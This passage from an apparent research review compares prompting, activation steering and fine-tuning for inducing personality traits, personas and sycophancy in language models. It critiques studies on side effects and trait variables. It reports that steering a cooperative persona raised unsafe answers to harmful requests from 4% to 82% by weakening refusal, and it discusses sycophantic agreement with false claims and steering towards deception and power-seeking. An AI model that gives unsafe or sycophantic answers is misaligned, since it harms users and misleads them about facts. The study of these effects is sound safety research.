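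Each benchmark result comes from a single run, and a change of 0.08 on GAIA corresponds to only about four tasks. The bias scores also look unstable, because the adapter changed bias in opposite directions on Gemma and Llama for four of the five traits.

The drop of 0.45 on MMLU is too large to be noise, but it may not mean that the model lost knowledge. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 0.25, so the model could lose 0.45 and still beat guessing only if it started above 0.70, which is unlikely for a model with two billion parameters. The steered model probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions, although Handa and colleagues describe its text as coherent.

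### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak compared prompting and steering on a wider range of behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025, retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?* in January 2026). The 50 behaviours included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built vectors from opposed prompts, added them at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. The prompts simply told the model who to be.

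| Target | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering matched prompting on the first two rows and fell far behind on the others. It also degraded the answers more than prompting did. The steered answers had an average relevance to the question of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and their coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

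Bas and Novak attribute the pattern to a difference between dispositions and knowledge. A disposition such as neuroticism affects how the model says things, whatever the topic, so one direction might be enough to change it. Playing Marie Curie also requires facts about her life. A prompt supplies her name, which the model can use to recall those facts. A vector averaged over many answers may capture a scientist's tone without those facts.

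Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by putting the relevant facts in the question and steering again. If the score for Marie Curie rose to the level of prompting, missing knowledge would be the likely cause, but if it stayed low, the vector itself would be the more likely problem. The formatting results don't fit this explanation well, because steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters, and neither requires biographical knowledge.

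The paper's results also conflict. In the comparison above, steering scored much higher on personality traits than on stock characters. But in a separate experiment on steering strength, Bas and Novak report that stock characters and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower. They don't reconcile these findings. The drop in relevance and coherence is also hard to interpret because the averages cover all trials. If these include the strongest settings, where the text broke down, the drop at a sensible strength would be smaller than the averages suggest.

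The methods section describes fine-tuning as a third approach, but the paper reports no results for it. The study therefore can't show whether an adapter would behave like the prompt or like the vector.

### Unsafe answers from prompted and steered personas

The largest reversal appears in *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models 24 personas defined by Big Five traits and measured how often each persona answered harmful requests unsafely. When the personas were set by prompting, their rankings were similar across models, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.96.

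These rankings did not carry over to steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between prompting and steering was −0.37. A persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness gave unsafe answers 4% of the time when prompted and 82% when steered, the highest rate of any steered persona. The same persona showed this reversal in one of two reasoning models. The evidence that the rankings reverse in general is weaker, because the correlation across 24 personas has a p-value of 0.07.

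Li and colleagues checked whether steering had simply produced a stronger persona. They had a judge model rate three personas' traits on 50 everyday questions, then chose the steering strength whose average ratings were closest to those from prompting. The cooperative persona's unsafe rate was still 4% when prompted and 82% when steered. A careless persona had a lower unsafe rate when steered, at 30% compared with 41% when prompted.

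Their explanation is that, in Llama, the vector for conscientiousness points slightly away from a direction associated with refusal (average cosine −0.16). Adding the vector could therefore weaken refusal, while describing a careful, organised person in a prompt would not.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. In Qwen3.5-9B, the trait vectors had the same pattern of positive and negative cosines with refusal, but the steered conscientious persona gave unsafe answers only 3.5% of the time. On Llama, steering towards either end of any single trait raised the unsafe rate from the neutral baseline of 4% to between 9% and 81%, whereas a simple linear account predicts that opposite vectors have opposite effects. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the trait. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much.

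### Five explanations for a disagreement

The methods could disagree for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once. In the table, "candidate" means an internal state that researchers suspect is the variable for the trait.

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Unequal strength | The disagreement disappears when the methods produce equal trait scores. |
| A method that fails to reach the variable | The failing method leaves the candidate unchanged, and a better version of the same method raises it. |
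| Off-target effects | Both methods raise the candidate, but their other effects differ and persist when researchers hold it fixed. |
| One label covering several variables | The methods change different parts of the trait, and researchers can block each part separately. |
| No variable at all | No candidate explains the effects of more than one method, although the same search finds variables for other behaviours. |

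### Unequal strength

Strength matching means setting two interventions so that they produce equal trait scores before comparing their other effects. If a vector at strength α gives a trait score of T(α), researchers choose α so that

T(α) = trait score with the prompt

Suppose a prompt raises sycophancy by 40 points and lowers accuracy by 2. Adding a vector at strength 1 raises sycophancy by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 3, while at strength 2 it raises sycophancy by 40 and lowers accuracy by 10. When both methods raise sycophancy by 40 points, the vector lowers accuracy five times as much as the prompt, but a test at strength 1 alone would make the accuracy losses look similar.

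Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, trait scores rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. A vector can therefore reach the same target score at two strengths, one on each side of the peak. Researchers should use the lower strength, because the higher one makes the output less coherent and relevant without raising the trait score.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single setting by plotting side effects against trait scores. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plotted these curves for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for most methods. They measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety, among other areas. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting baseline without causing larger side effects overall.

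Matching methods on one side effect doesn't match them on the others. Heyman and Vandeputte found that their steering method, applied at every layer, beat prompting at equal coherence. Yang and colleagues tested the same method more broadly and found that it raised concept scores on the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. The targets were mostly concepts rather than traits, so the balance between gains and side effects could differ for sycophancy.

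Adapters and prompts are harder to match in strength. Banayeeanzade and colleagues controlled the strength of fine-tuning by varying the number of training steps. They also excluded methods whose outputs averaged below 4 out of 5 for fluency, on the grounds that disfluent output reflects a failure of the method rather than an effect of the emotion. Adverbs such as "slightly" give only coarse control over a prompt's strength, so it is often easier to fix the prompt and adjust the vector and the adapter to match it.

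In the Big Five study, the prompt and the vector raised agreeableness by similar amounts (0.50 and 0.44), but the vector reduced accuracy more than six times as much. For every trait except openness, the vector had the smallest trait gain and the largest loss of accuracy. A vector that was only too weak would not produce this pattern, but one whose strength was past the point where the trait gain peaks could. Handa and colleagues chose strengths for their effect on the trait and did not state a limit on the loss of accuracy. Testing several strengths would show whether a weaker vector could raise agreeableness as much while losing less accuracy.

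The persona study matched prompting and steering on average across three personas, but the match was weakest for the cooperative persona, which mattered most. Its trait scores under the two methods differed by 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2. A mismatch of this size seems unlikely to explain a change from 4% to 82%, but matching each persona separately would be more convincing.

Li and colleagues also tried weaker steering on five personas. At the weakest setting, the average unsafe rate was only 11%, but the personas' ranking was still nearly the reverse of their ranking under prompting, with a correlation of −0.90. Overly strong steering is therefore a less likely explanation for the disagreement. But with five personas, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

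Unequal steering strength is a more serious problem when comparing models. Li and colleagues used the same steering setting in all four models for the main experiment, although activations differ greatly in size between models, and they matched trait expression only on Llama. On Gemma, the steered personas gave unsafe answers 9.5% to 11.7% of the time, close to the neutral baseline of 10.7%. Persona may have little effect on Gemma's safety, or the vectors may have been too weak to change its persona at all.

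### A method that fails to reach the variable

Adding a vector can fail to change a trait even if the model has a variable for that trait. The vector may point in the wrong direction, enter at the wrong layer or stay constant where the variable needs to change from token to token. Suppose a prompt raises a candidate variable from 1 to 3 and sycophancy rises with it, but a vector leaves the candidate at 1 and sycophancy unchanged. This failure is evidence against the vector, and it mildly supports the candidate, because sycophancy stayed the same when the candidate did.

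Heyman and Vandeputte raised trait scores significantly in every model they tested just by letting the steering strength vary at a single layer instead of keeping it constant. The lower scores with constant strength therefore reflected a weakness of the method, since steering could bring out the traits more strongly in the same models.

Difference-of-means directions steered much worse than prompts on *AxBench*, even though they were among the best methods for detecting concepts in text. In *The Steerable Self*, removing a direction from the activations did not reliably change personality, even at the layers where adding difference-of-means vectors worked best. The models may not depend on that direction without steering, or they may have other ways to produce the trait.

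A weak steering method is a likely explanation for the results on public figures in Bas and Novak's study. Bas and Novak tried one layer and one kind of vector, and they acknowledge that other layers might work better. Researchers would need to try a stronger method, such as trained steering at several layers, before concluding that steering can't produce knowledge-heavy roles.

Prompts can fail too. In the Big Five study, the prompt raised agreeableness by only 0.50 on Gemma and 0.32 on Llama, while the adapters raised it by 0.97 and 0.95, so the score had room to rise further under the prompt. The prompt may not have affected whatever the adapters changed. Alternatively, the adapters may have learned surface cues that raise the classifier's score, because their training examples and the test questions came from the same dataset. Handa and colleagues noticed that adapters could make a model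 use emojis and took this as evidence that it had learned an abstract trait, but a learned style would explain it equally well. Scores from people, or from a judge unconnected to the dataset, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Off-target effects

An off-target profile is a list of an intervention's effects on many behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built such profiles for about 50 steering vectors in each of three models. They applied every vector at five strengths, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal. For each prompt they fitted a line of score against strength, then averaged the slopes:

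effect = average slope × range of strengths

For example, if a behaviour's score rises by 0.1 points for each unit of strength over a range of 4 units, the effect is 0.4 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the off-target effects were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. Off-target effects of this size therefore depend on the vector's direction, and measuring only the target trait misses most of steering's effects.

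One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation across all the profiles. Many vectors made answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. This creates the same difficulty as the shared part of an activation shift. A sycophancy vector and an extraversion prompt could have similar profiles simply because both make the model write more. Researchers should subtract the average profile for each method, as in trait-centring, and check whether profiles for the same trait still match better than profiles for different traits.

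Banayeeanzade and colleagues found some side effects that were more distinctive. Joy made models less robust to false information and less careful about privacy, while anger made them more toxic but better at resisting leaks. If a prompt, a vector and an adapter for anger all produced this unusual combination, a shared cause would be more plausible than if all three just made the answers longer.

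Goyal and Daumé distinguish effects on general abilities, effects on closely related behaviours, and effects that appear only when the inputs change. The benchmarks in the Big Five study mostly cover general abilities. For agreeableness, measuring closely related behaviours such as warmth and sycophancy would probably be more informative.

The prompts lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.06 to 0.08 whatever the trait, so the loss probably came from the long prompt with its many examples, or from being given a persona at all. When we centre these results in the same way, by subtracting each method's average, the effect of raising agreeableness is 0.00 for the prompt, −0.19 for the vector and −0.06 for the adapter. If agreeableness itself made the model less accurate, the prompt should have shown some extra loss too. Most of the vector's loss therefore looks like a side effect of that particular vector,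 which could be due to its different training data or to excessive strength.

The profiles also weaken the geometric explanation of the persona results. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. More generally, the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other's behaviours.

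Cosines predict side effects poorly, partly because the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict opposite effects. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering would change later layers and predicting side effects from those changes. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects they flagged as major.

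None of these profiles compares steering with prompting or fine-tuning. For the cooperative persona, a fuller test would match the trait scores across the methods, then add the vector while holding at its normal value an internal variable that may represent conscientiousness and agreeableness. If the model still gave unsafe answers, the vector would be causing them through something other than that variable.

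### One label covering several variables

Two methods may raise different behaviors that researchers call by the same name. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model accepts a false claim that it would otherwise reject, from sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are fantastic". Suppose a prompt raises praise by 30 points and agreement by 10, while a vector raises praise by 10 and agreement by 30. The average of the two rises by 20 points in both cases, but the vector would reduce factual accuracy more, because only agreement makes the model repeat false claims.

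Researchers should score praise and agreement separately to identify this cause. Matching the methods' strength on the overall score would not help, because the overall scores are already equal. If blocking one candidate variable removes the rise in praise and blocking another removes the rise in agreement, regardless of which method caused each rise, the label covers two variables.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a vector that reduces sycophancy and found that it captured agreement in general, including agreement with true statements. The vector reduced agreement with correct but difficult facts by 30% when prompts had neutral wording, but by only 3% when they had the casual wording that the researchers had used to build it. The model was sycophantic 93% of the time with casual wording and 5% with neutral wording. A comparison that used only one wording could therefore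 make the vector look precise or damaging, depending on the wording.

In the persona study, Machiavellianism and narcissism have identical Big Five profiles, so they receive identical steering vectors, and both gave unsafe answers 60% of the time on Llama when steered. Their prompts frame the personas differently, and the unsafe rates under prompting were 24% and 35%. The prompts evidently convey something that the five trait levels do not. That extra content could explain part of the disagreement between prompting and steering, but not why the cooperative persona reversed so sharply.

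In the Big Five study, this explanation is most plausible for agreeableness, because it combines tendencies such as trust, altruism and compliance. The adapter might have raised compliance while the prompt raised friendliness. Scoring these facets separately would test this. In Bas and Novak's study, "misaligned behaviours" is also a mixed category. Steering scored above prompting on hallucination and power-seeking but below prompted Llama on psychopathy, so the small average advantage of 1.9 points averages over differences in both directions.

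### No variable at all

The methods could also disagree because the model has no variable for the trait. Each method would then produce the behaviour in a different way, for example by copying phrases, changing the tone or making "yes" more likely.

*Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (2024) made an early argument for this view. Its researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to recognise personality in other models' answers to open-ended questions. They concluded that personality doesn't seem to endure in language models as it does in people. But unstable behaviour is only weak evidence that there is no underlying variable, because a variable whose value depends on the situation would also make behaviour change between contexts.

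Failing to find a variable is informative only if the search would probably have found one that existed. In the earlier worked example, the test detected an existing variable half the time, and a failure lowered the probability that there was one from 0.30 to 0.18. If a more thorough search would detect an existing variable 90% of the time, with the same 5% false positive rate, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105 and lowers the probability to about 0.04. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by running the same search on behaviours for which blocking experiments have already found a variable, such as refusal.

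None of the three studies ran such a search, so their disagreements can't show that a trait has no variable. That conclusion is most plausible for the public figures. The model may have no single quantity for being Marie Curie, because her name could bring up many separate facts and associations. A prompt would then work by retrieving them, but a vector would have no single quantity to increase. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, excessive steering strength and contaminated vectors are simpler explanations to test first.
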